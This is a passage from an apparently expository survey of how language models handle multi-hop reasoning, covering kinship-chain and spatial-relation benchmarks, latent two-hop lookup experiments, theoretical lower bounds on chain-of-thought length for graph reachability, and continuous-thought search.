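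### A kinship chain worked by hand

Sinha and colleagues give a short example from CLUTRR, their benchmark of family stories. Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank phones his brother, Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are related.

| Fact in the story | Person reached | Relation to Brett |
|---|---|---|
| Brett is Frank's father | Frank | Son |
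| Boyd is Frank's brother | Boyd | Son, because a son's brother is a son |
| Jim is Boyd's son | Jim | Grandson, because a son's son is a grandson |

Unless the researchers add extra facts, the people in a CLUTRR story form a chain graph, here with Brett at one end and Jim at the other, so finding the path takes no search. The difficulty lies in the last column. Following links only requires remembering the current node, but here the model must also keep track of the relation built up so far and update it at every hop. Updating it requires a rule for each pair of relations, and the benchmark's twenty relations form 400 ordered pairs. Order matters because a mother's brother is an uncle, while a brother's mother is a mother. The model must also reverse some facts. For example, it must infer that Frank is Brett's son from the fact that Brett is Frank's father.

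The doubling method, which covers eight hops in three steps, also becomes less dependable. Two halves of a path always join into a path, but combining family relations can lose information. If a model combines the last two facts of the story first, the result is that Jim is Frank's nephew. A son's nephew is not necessarily a grandson, because he could be the child of the son's wife's brother.

### Short chains in training, long chains in the test

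Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories with two to three facts or two to four facts, using 5,000 stories of each length, and tested them on stories with up to ten facts. The characters had random names so that the models could not use their identities, and the test stories used wordings the models had not seen. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the chains grew longer. All the models did better when the training set also included four-fact stories.

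Much of the text models' difficulty in 2019 was in reading the stories, however. A graph neural network that received the facts as a labeled graph scored 100% on stories of two and three facts, while the best text model, built on the language model BERT, scored 67%. When the training and test stories shared wordings, the text models were competitive with the graph network. Crowd workers under time pressure scored above 70% on stories of up to three facts and only 40–50% on stories of four to six, while trained annotators with unlimited time got every story right.

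Extra facts turn the chain into a graph in which the model must choose a route. When Sinha and colleagues added a second, longer route between two people on the path, the graph network's score fell from 100% to 24%. After training on such stories, it reached 98%. Its perfect score on clean stories had therefore depended on there being only one route. Some text models did better with the extra facts, and one rose from 58% to 76%. The researchers suspect that the added sentences revealed details such as a character's gender.

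Seven years later, models still make errors on long stories. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) compares several systems on stories of eight to ten relations. One method extracts composition rules from a model's written reasoning and repairs the steps that break them. It gets 62% right with a four-billion-parameter model and 75% with GPT-5.4. If errors at each step were independent, 75% accuracy on nine-fact stories would mean each of the eight combinations succeeds about 96.5% of the time. Frontier reasoning models score higher than the paper's own system.

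That system contains a component that learns the rules from correct answers alone. Given the stories as graphs, it solves every story of five to ten relations, and its only errors are on nine short stories for which CLUTRR's own rules yield two different answers. Given the text, the system scores close to 62% on the longest stories. The gap between graph and text therefore remains, and errors in reading the text limit this system's accuracy on long chains.

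### When one path is not enough

Combining two relations normally gives one answer in CLUTRR, but combining two relations between regions in space often leaves several possibilities open. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tests models on such relations using RCC-8, a system of eight relations, exactly one of which holds between any two regions. Two regions may be apart, touch from outside, partly overlap, or be equal. In the other four relations, one region lies inside the other, either reaching its edge or not, and either region can be the inner one.

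Suppose region *a* touches *b* from outside, and *b* partly overlaps *c*. Region *d* lies inside *a* without reaching its edge and also partly overlaps *c*. The question is how *a* relates to *c*.

| Path | What the path allows |
|---|---|
| *a* – *b* – *c* | Apart, touching, partial overlap, or *a* inside *c* |
| *a* – *d* – *c* | Partial overlap, or *c* inside *a* |
| Both together | Partial overlap |

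Neither path alone determines the answer, so a solver has to track the set of possibilities along each path and keep only those that appear in every set. An ordinary program can do this in polynomial time. Khalid and colleagues put the full table of composition rules in the prompt, so the models didn't have to know the rules in advance. They also tested a similar system of 13 relations between time intervals. The reasoning model o3-mini scored as follows, in percent.

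| Paths | Hops per path | Regions | Time intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 5 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 9 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 34 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 | 36 |
| Chance level | | 12.5 | 7.7 |

Each score comes from only 50 problems, so differences of about ten points mean little. Adding a second path lowered accuracy by much more than that. Graph size alone can't explain the drop, because both systems scored 22 points lower on two paths of five hops than on one path of nine hops, though the two paths have at most ten edges, about as many as the single path. Smaller reasoning models did far worse. As the number of paths grew, they also listed a rapidly shrinking share of them in their written reasoning, so they often lacked part of the evidence.

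Models with extra training on small problems reached similar scores in a different way. On the region problems with two paths of nine hops, the per-relation results for Qwen2.5 14B add up to about 46% correct, close to o3-mini's 48%. But Qwen got all ten "equal" cases right and none of the 17 cases in which the first region lies inside the second without touching its edge. It had learned a shortcut for paths on which every link but one is "equal". The remaining link is then the answer, so the model can ignore the table and the other path. The correct answers from o3-mini were spread over nearly all the relations, which suggests that it applied the table, though with many mistakes.

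These scores date from early 2025. *QSTRBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial and temporal relations, cites tests in which newer reasoning models were more accurate on RCC-8, so current models may well do better.

### When the links themselves are unreliable

CLUTRR states each fact once, and each fact is true, but knowledge gathered from ordinary text is less tidy. In *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019) ask how far anyone could reason over such knowledge. They imagine a meaning graph, which connects concepts and contains no errors, but which nobody can see. Any reasoning system has to work with a second graph, the linguistic graph, which connects words.

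A random process produces the linguistic graph from the meaning graph:

- Each concept becomes several words, as "crisps" and "potato chips" name one snack.
- Each true link survives with a probability below 1, because texts leave things out.
- False links appear with a small probability, because texts contain mistakes.
- A test of whether two words mean the same thing is sometimes wrong, so it may treat the "bat" that flies as the "bat" used in sports.

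The task is to decide from the linguistic graph whether a path of a given length joins two concepts in the meaning graph. Khashabi and colleagues prove that this can be done reliably over a few hops when there is little noise. With moderately more noise, no algorithm can do it once the distance between the concepts grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of concepts.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If 100,000 words have about ten false links each, the formula for random graphs gives an average distance of about five hops between two words through false links alone. A path of five or six hops therefore exists between most pairs of words, whether or not their meanings are related, so finding one is not evidence that they are. With a million words and the same number of false links per word, the average is only about one hop longer.

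The theorem covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, but it assumes difficult conditions in which errors are random and independent and the solver is told only whether two words are linked or similar. A model that reads whole sentences can usually distinguish the meanings of a word such as "bat" from context, which lowers the noise. The result applies best to long chains assembled from many separate texts. In a short story that states every fact, the only noise comes from the model's reading errors.

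### Two stated facts and no written steps

A model that can't write anything before its answer can fail to combine even two plainly stated facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of text. The test gives three people's birth years, then names three more people and states whose birth year each one shares. The model has to complete a sentence about someone in the second group, such as "Bob was born in the year of". If Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model must find Ann and then her year.

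Every model repeated a directly stated birth year correctly at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, almost all stayed near 33.3%, the score for guessing among three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. A score of 50% is weak evidence that a model made both hops, since it would score the same by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two.

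Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the largest models had 32 layers and Sanford and colleagues' small transformers covered 16 hops with six. Those small models trained only on lookups, while ordinary text apparently gives little practice at them. Allen-Zhu also reports that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learn multi-hop lookup from synthetic data, and recommends mixing such examples into pretraining early. The 8-billion-parameter models had no training beyond pretraining, and larger models may learn the skill without special data.

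### A guess that passes for two hops

When the facts come from memory, a correct answer is harder to interpret. One example is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the middle node that the sentence does not name.

A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" can correctly answer Yoko Ono without using the intermediate link, John Lennon. Texts that mention the song often mention Ono, so the title alone can make her name the most likely continuation. This shortcut works whenever the two ends of a chain often occur in the same texts, which is common for famous people and their works.

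Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered out such guesses by removing parts of the question. They shortened "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" to "the spouse of the performer" and "the spouse of Imagine". If a model still answered Yoko Ono to either, they dropped the question for that model. Of 82,020 questions, they dropped between 8,000 and 12,000 for each of six models, because correct answers to them could have been mistaken for two-hop reasoning. To study failures, they kept only questions for which the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

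The filter doesn't rule out that a model read that Yoko Ono married the singer of "Imagine" and stored this as a single fact. Testing with invented facts does rule this out. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts that they had learned in extra training, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

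Another approach is to combine unrelated real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) links such facts through numbers. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts would discuss the two together. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

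### Why the second lookup can come too late

Attention can use a fact in the prompt at every layer, but a fact in the weights is stored in particular layers, and a forward pass goes through the layers once, in order. The model can't look up Lennon's spouse before it has identified Lennon. If it identifies him in layer 10, but the weights that connect him with Yoko Ono are in layer 8, that layer has already run. The model would then fail on the two-hop question, even though it would correctly answer a direct question about Lennon's spouse.

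Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to see when each entity appears. They copied a model's internal state for one token into a second prompt, designed to elicit a description of an unknown thing, and checked whether the model then described Lennon. On questions answered correctly, the 40-layer Llama 2 13B held the bridge entity by layer 8 on average and the final answer by layer 17. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the averages were layers 27 and 31. The method found the bridge entity in only about half to three-quarters of the correct cases, so the models may have reached the other answers in a different way.

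When models failed, the bridge entity tended to appear at a later layer. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, it appeared at layer 12 instead of layer 9. This pattern is suggestive, but in two of the six models the entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. The researchers took the internal state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and let the model continue, so that the layers in between ran again on a state that already contained the bridge entity. In up to 66% of the failed cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. But a model with 32 layers offers nearly 500 such choices, and a case counted as a success if any of them worked, so luck may account for part of the figure.

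Experiments with small models support the same conclusion. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, which they split into two pools. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop examples used facts from only one pool. They then tested the model on new combinations.

| Source of the first fact | Source of the second fact | Result |
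|---|---|---|
| Pool A | Pool A | Perfect after long training |
| Pool B | Pool A | Improved later in training |
| Pool A | Pool B | Near chance |
| Pool B | Pool B | Near chance |

The model could use a fact it had only seen alone as the first hop but not as the second. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers pass it on to the output. The upper layers, where the second hop takes place, therefore never learn to look up the facts in pool B. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, which gave both lookups access to the same facts, and the model succeeded on all four combinations.

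The same account would also explain the results with invented facts. A model that has learned two invented facts separately cannot use either as a second hop. A real fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so it may be available in more layers.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute this orderly picture. They applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark. For correctly answered questions, the table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared. They read the first bridge, which is the entity reached after one hop, at the last token of the starting entity, and the answer at the last token of the question.

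| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J 6B: first bridge | GPT-J 6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

At two hops, both models follow the expected order, with the bridge entity appearing in an earlier layer than the answer. At three hops, the answer appears in Llama 3 well before the second bridge entity, which emerges at layer 7.4. At four hops, it appears before even the first. This could not happen if each hop depended on the result of the previous one. GPT-J shows no such reversal at four hops, but it answered only 42 of those questions correctly. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that deeper layers select among them.

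This recall looks a lot like guessing from names that occur together. Liu and colleagues compare it to intuition and find that it matters more in weaker models and on longer chains. Their accuracy figures also suggest that the questions are guessable. On questions whose individual facts it could recall, Llama 3 8B got 59% right at two hops and 41% at both three and four, whereas a chain of real lookups should lose accuracy with the fourth hop. On Greenblatt's questions, which leave little room for guessing, much stronger models were near chance at four hops.

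The inversion is therefore good evidence that a model can answer correctly without passing through the bridge entities, but much weaker evidence that it can perform a true second lookup before the first. Showing the latter would require questions that rule out guessing. Biran and colleagues did filter out guesses on two-hop questions, and there the lookups occurred in the expected order.

### How many hops models manage from memory

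Greenblatt tested models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. In some runs, a count from 1 to 300 followed the question. This filler adds no information and no layers, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Accuracy was as follows, in percent.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17 | 5 |
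| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance, a sharper drop than the results at fewer hops suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by slightly less than half from two hops to three, and at that rate it would still have scored about 19% at four. Models released since these tests may handle longer chains.

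Missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing. There is a further doubt about the Gemini scores, because the developer offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it by giving the model a partly written answer to continue, and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

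The number of facts matters less than whether one depends on another. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to fail at adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can do both in parallel, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right sum in 128 out of 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 76 plus 6, or 82, so the answer is lead, which the model can look up only after it has the sum. Gemini got this right about 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini scored 89% when asked for the sum and 36% when asked for the element, while Opus 4.5 scored 86% and 7%.

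Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables that the model could search by matching strings. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing out any steps. It can therefore carry out at least three dependent lookups before answering, far more than Allen-Zhu's smaller models managed. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it failed on most two-hop questions. This contrast is consistent with the main obstacle being where the weights store a fact rather than how many steps fit into a forward pass. The repetition probably helped too, because the model has already identified which entry it needs when it reads the tables a second time.

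## What written reasoning adds and what it costs

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both did far better on multi-step questions when they could reason in writing. Writing lets a model run more steps in sequence than it has layers, because each new token brings another forward pass. A model with 40 layers that writes 500 tokens can run up to 20,000 layers in succession. The text also serves as memory, since a later pass can read a node's name instead of retracing the search that led to it.

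### A search written out line by line

The worked graph has the edges (2,3), (4,1), (3,6), (5,4) and (5,3), with start 5 and target 6. A model could write out BFS on it as follows.

| Line written | What the model has to look up |
|---|---|
| Start at 5 | The start node in the question |
| Take 5, reach 4 and 3 | The edges that begin with 5 |
| Take 4, reach 1 | The next node not yet taken, and the edges that begin with 4 |
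| Take 3, reach 6 | The next node not yet taken, and the edges that begin with 3 |
| 6 is the target, so yes | The target in the question |

Each line needs only a few lookups. The model finds the earliest node that it has reached but not yet taken, finds the edges that begin with it, and checks the nodes at their far ends against the earlier lines. None of this depends on how far away the target is. A longer path takes more lines, but a line gets harder only in that there is more text to look through. (Even that was a problem for the small models of Saparov and colleagues.)

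Extra tokens help much less if they carry no intermediate results. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, show this for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing the running parity after each bit, which takes one token per bit. If the model can only repeat a meaningless token, the number of tokens it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length, under their assumptions about attention. Small transformers they trained also gained little from such filler.

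### Learning what to write

A useful trace helps a model only if the model has learned to write it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this learning problem with the "cycle task". The graph has 2n nodes, which form either one cycle or two cycles of n nodes each. The model must decide whether two given nodes are connected. If there is one cycle, the two nodes are n hops apart, and if there are two, they lie in different cycles. Every node has the same number of edges in both cases, so the degree shortcut does not work.

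The amount of training that GPT-2-style models with 10 to 85 million parameters needed rose steeply as n grew. The smallest model could not learn the task at n = 7, where the graph has 14 nodes, in 100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each.

Abbe and colleagues explain the failure with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, gives some information about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions S for which

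I(X[S], P̂; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

Here X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the token counts, Y for the answer and I for mutual information. The right-hand side means the information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than some inverse power of n.

For n = 3, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. In both cases, six of the 15 possible pairs of edges share a node, so looking at two edges can't distinguish the graphs. Looking at three edges can, because they may form a triangle, which the hexagon does not contain. In general, any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

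Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the predictions a little. On the cycle task, a model that combines fewer than n edges does no better than guessing, so training has no partial success to build on. Ordinary random graphs do allow partial success. On graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but apparently by using node degrees.

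It is a conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn only tasks whose globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. Abbe and colleagues prove one case, that a transformer starting from random weights cannot efficiently learn a variant of the cycle task with three cycles in place of two. The barrier also concerns a fixed mixture of examples. The balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues included many small lookaheads, where a few edges reveal the answer, which may be why their models overcame the barrier.

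A scratchpad, meaning room to write before answering, doesn't remove the barrier if training scores only the final answer. An untrained model fills the scratchpad with random tokens, and changing one of them doesn't improve the answer until nearly all the others are right. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to this case.

Training the model on the intermediate steps does work. For the cycle task, the trace follows the edges from the first node until it reaches the second node or returns to the first. Each token in this trace depends on very few others, so the globality degree falls to 3, and transformers learned the task easily as n grew.

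These models had still not learned to search for as long as necessary. Abbe and colleagues trained one on 24-node graphs in which the trace always took 6 steps, then tested it on 24-node graphs that required 12. The model soon became perfect on the 6-step graphs but failed on the 12-step ones, although the prompts were equally long.

One remedy, the inductive scratchpad, divides the reasoning trace into states. When the model writes a new state, it can see only the question and the previous state, and the positions are renumbered as if the new state were the first. The model therefore practises the same step throughout the chain. With this method, a model trained on 6 steps generalized to 12. The method also worked on longer inputs in other tasks. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on addition with up to 10 digits could handle 18 digits.

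A search on a cycle can discard its earlier states without harm, because it needs only the current node to continue. In a graph with branches, each state would have to repeat which nodes the search has visited and which it has found but not yet visited, so the text would grow much faster than the number of steps.

### How many tokens a search needs

A very short scratchpad adds little in theory. Abbe and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 if its scratchpad grows only logarithmically with input length. Such a transformer still cannot solve reachability in general, assuming the usual conjectures.

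Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove a much higher minimum number of reasoning tokens without relying on a conjecture. They extend the BAPO model, in which the later part of a prompt receives only a small summary and a few fetched tokens from the earlier part, by applying those limits to every reasoning token. If the limits stay constant as graphs grow, reachability on graphs with m edges requires a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least in proportion to m.

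The proof constructs two graphs that look identical to the model at every step:

1. Take a fixed number of separate chains of equal length. The prompt lists their edges first and then asks whether a certain start leads to a certain end. Cut the prompt just before the question.
2. For every possible summary, question and reasoning step, work out which edges the model would fetch. Put those edges into every version of the graph.
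3. If the reasoning is short, these edges make up at most half of the total. Somewhere along the chains, enough edges are still free that one can reconnect them in many ways, so that different starts lead to different ends.
4. There are more ways to reconnect them than there are summaries. Two of the graphs must therefore have the same summary, and some start leads to a given end in only one of them.
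5. Ask about that start and end. The model receives the same question, summary and fetched edges for both graphs, so it writes the same first token. The same then holds for the second token and all later ones. The final answer is the same too, and it is wrong for one of the graphs.

The proof shows how fast the minimum reasoning length grows, but it gives no useful figure for a particular graph. With a one-bit summary and one fetched token, it rules out only reasoning shorter than about m/144 tokens, which is two tokens for a graph of 303 edges.

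The theorem also concerns long paths, because the number of chains is fixed and their length grows in proportion to m. It does not imply that a model needs a token per edge to find a four-hop path in a large graph.

A model can follow a single chain of pointers using far fewer written tokens than the size of the prompt might suggest. Suppose the prompt is a numbered list in which each entry gives the number of the next entry to visit. The model can write down each entry as it reaches it, so k steps take k tokens however long the list is. Without written steps, this task is BAPO-hard if k grows with the list.

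For general graphs, Tomlinson and colleagues give a search method that takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes, because it copies out the status of all n nodes each time it visits one. Each token then requires at most three fetched tokens and no summary. On dense graphs, where the number of edges m is close to n², this matches the minimum. On sparse graphs the gap is wide. With 101 nodes and 303 edges, the method may write about 10,000 tokens. It is an open question whether a number closer to m + n would be enough.

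(For this upper bound they had to tighten the BAPO model. In the original version, the summary can be the result of any computation, however difficult. A model could therefore copy out the whole prompt, so that a complete copy lies on one side of any cut, and then get the answer to any yes/no problem for free. The tighter version requires that the summary itself be something a BAPO can compute.)

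Amiri and colleagues reach a similar minimum from different assumptions. Their bound is |E| log |V| tokens, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. The logarithm appears because they write each node's name in binary, whereas Tomlinson and colleagues use one token per edge. Both bounds are therefore proportional to the prompt's length.

| | BAPO with written reasoning | Hard-attention transformer |
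|---|---|---|
| What limits each step | A constant-size summary and a constant number of fetched tokens | Each attention head reads exactly one position; layers and heads stay constant |
| Form of an edge | One token | Two binary numbers |
| Minimum length | Order of m | Order of \|E\| log \|V\| |
| Best known method | Order of n² | Matches the minimum |
| Relies on a conjecture | No | No |

The hard-attention bound comes from rewriting parity as a path question. The graph has two rows of nodes, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. Each 0 in the string becomes two edges that stay in their rows, and each 1 becomes two edges that cross between rows. Whether a path runs from the start to the end of the odd row therefore depends on every bit. But if the reasoning is short, one can fix some of the input so that all the attention heads attend only to the fixed part. The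 many remaining bits then can't change the model's answer, so the model can't compute parity.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can solve reachability on the graphs in this proof, so the bound depends on the assumption that each attention head reads one position, whereas heads in real models average over many. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve the task with much shorter reasoning. In their experiments, transformers trained to write a breadth-first search trace had perfect accuracy on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, while those trained without one scored at chance on all but very small graphs.

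### GPT-5.2 on graphs of up to 101 nodes

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on directed graphs of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101 nodes. All but the smallest graphs had about three edges per node. Each size had 250 cases with a path and 250 without, so random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning can be switched off, and in some runs the researchers asked for visible steps instead.

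| GPT-5.2 setting | Accuracy on reachability | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Fell to chance | None |
| Hidden reasoning at low, medium or high effort | Near-perfect at every size | Grew roughly linearly with graph size |
| Visible steps, no word limit | High at every size | Grew roughly linearly |
| Visible steps in exactly 50 or 100 words | Better than without steps, but fell as graphs grew | Fixed by the prompt |
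| Visible steps in exactly 200 words | Near-perfect even at 101 nodes | Fixed by the prompt |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much better with reasoning but used more tokens than GPT-5.2. Its hidden reasoning can't be turned off completely, but at the lowest setting, a budget of 128 tokens, its accuracy fell to chance.

Longer prompts alone don't explain the growth in length, because GPT-5.2's token use levelled off when it had to find the largest number in a list, which is a BAPO-easy task. But the reachability test increased nodes and edges together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

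The results also don't show much about long paths. For each graph with a path, the researchers first laid a path through half of the nodes, which gives 51 hops at the largest size. They then added random edges, for a total of 303 at that size. The paper acknowledges that these edges create shorter routes but doesn't report how short they are. By the formula for random graphs, the average distance would be about four hops. In two sample answers for 25-node graphs, where the original path had 13 hops, GPT-5.2 reached the target in one hop in one answer and two in the other.

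The cases without a path require more searching. They split the nodes into two halves with no edges between them, so ruling out a path at the largest size can mean searching 50 nodes and 151 edges. The linear growth in tokens therefore probably reflects wider searches rather than deeper ones. This growth is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it, because the theorem's hard cases are long chains.

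The success with 200 words suggests that the hidden reasoning is longer than it needs to be. If GPT-5.2 kept to the limit, it solved graphs of 303 edges with less than one word per edge.

GPT-5.2's visible searches were not always complete. In one 25-node case without a path, it followed instructions to search systematically, visiting all 12 nodes in the start node's half of the graph and listing 37 edges, the number the generator places there. In another, where the prompt said only to think step by step, it reached node 21 but never checked the edges leaving it. It also began to work backward from the target but stopped partway. It correctly answered no, but its search was too incomplete to rule out a path.

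### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can also use extra tokens on several independent attempts, then take a majority vote or choose an attempt that passes a check. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare this with a single longer attempt. Their task is to identify which one of two candidate nodes is connected to the start, so guessing scores 50%.

The simplest case has two separate chains of L nodes each, with the start at the end of one of them. Suppose each written step reveals the neighbors of one node. Then L − 1 steps are enough to walk to the other end. With (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, the model always misses the links at some position in both chains. Swapping those two links would swap the correct answers, so the model is right exactly half the time. Taking a majority vote over several answers does not help, because each answer is no better than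 chance.

This one-node-per-step picture is an assumption about how transformers reason, and Mirtaheri and colleagues say it lacks a direct proof. They prove a weaker result for transformers. If the complexity class L is not contained in TC0, a vote among polynomially many constant-length attempts cannot reliably solve the task, while one polynomial-length attempt can.

The experiments use bridge graphs. At each junction, a short route of three hops and a long route of five both lead to the next junction, and a third route is a dead end. From the second junction on, the model can also go back to the previous junction along the route it didn't take. A model that picks at random has a 1 in 3 chance of taking the short route at the first junction and a 1 in 4 chance at each later one, so its chance of taking the short route at all five stages is 1 in 768.

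The researchers trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of text, using the same number of tokens for each. A chain counted as correct only if it led from the start to a candidate without jumping between unconnected parts of the graph.

| Text used in training | Correct chains on five-stage graphs |
|---|---|
| The shortest path | 0.0% |
| A path found by depth-first search, without the detours | 11.16% |
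| The full depth-first search, with detours | About 100% |

The model trained on shortest paths could not identify the shortest route. Its accuracy on graphs of various sizes matched that of choosing at random at every junction. With a 1 in 768 chance per attempt, it would need about 1,770 attempts to have a 90% chance of following the shortest path at least once. The model trained on full searches needed only one attempt because it could backtrack.

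Three pretrained reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each showed the same pattern on a smaller bridge graph. They beat chance only after roughly a thousand tokens, many of which described a plan. Voting over several attempts barely helped until the chains were that long. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mix of chain length and number of attempts to depend on the problem. Longer chains also take more compute per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

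In a further experiment, the model trained on paths without detours learned to write longer chains without being given examples of them. It occasionally took a wrong turn, went back and still reached the target, although its training data contained no backtracking. The researchers collected its correct chains, trained it further on them, and repeated the process. On three-stage graphs, the share of correct chains rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds, and the average chain grew longer. Unlike the models with unguided scratchpads studied by Abbe and colleagues, this model already succeeded about a fifth of the time, so there were correct chains for training to reinforce.

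### Several search fronts in one vector

A model's final layer may represent several candidate nodes at once, but the model has to choose one when it writes a token. Continuous chain of thought, a method called Coconut, skips this choice by feeding the final layer's output vector, a list of numbers, back in as the next input.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that such a vector can hold a whole breadth-first search. Let V_c be the set of nodes reachable from the start within c hops, and u_v the vector for node v. They construct a two-layer transformer whose c-th continuous thought is

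t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_(v ∈ V_c) u_v.

In the worked graph, the thought begins as node 5 alone. It combines nodes 5, 4 and 3 after one step, and nodes 5, 4, 3, 1 and 6 after two. To decide whether node 5 leads to 6 or to 2, the model compares the thought with both candidates and finds only 6 in it.

The first layer copies the two ends of every edge into a single token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to all edges that start at nodes it already contains, and adds the nodes at their far ends. The feedforward part removes noise and gives every node equal weight. Each step is one full round of breadth-first search, so the model needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter. The best comparable result for written tokens requires on the order of n² steps.

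Continuous thoughts save steps by searching many branches at once. A chain graph has only one branch, so the model needs about as many continuous thoughts as it would need written nodes. The vector also has to be wide, and in the construction its length grows in proportion to the number of node names so that the names don't interfere with one another. The minimum of Tomlinson and colleagues doesn't apply to such a vector, because it assumes that each step adds just one token from a limited vocabulary.

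Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models on questions that take three or four hops and offer two candidates. Models that used continuous thoughts had nearly perfect accuracy. Models that wrote their steps got about 75%, no better than models that answered immediately, and a 12-layer model with written steps got 83%. But the written steps in the training data listed only the nodes of the correct path, so the models still had to make the difficult choice before writing the first token, as the shortest-path model did on bridge graphs. A fairer comparison would have included a model trained to write out its search, including detours.

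The trained model's thoughts largely matched the construction's predictions, though less evenly. At the first step, edges leaving reachable nodes received an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path still received 2.23. The model seems to have narrowed its search toward the right route instead of following every branch to the end. It was just as accurate and searched in a similar way when the researchers used randomly chosen nodes at the right distance as the intermediate targets, so always being shown the correct path in training does not fully explain the narrowing.

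## Reasoning models on graphs of growing depth

GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly on graphs of up to 101 nodes, but the targets were probably only a few hops away. Testing depth requires graphs where a search must go far before the right first step becomes clear. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated such graphs for their Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD). It appeared in October 2025 and contains 2,220 problems.

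Most of the graphs have 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and a lookahead between 2 and 800, with ten graphs for each combination. The rest are chain graphs with depths of 2 to 1,536. Each graph appears in two forms. In one, the model gets a list of edges and must write out the whole path. In the other, it gets a set of "if A then B" sentences and must name only the next step of a proof.

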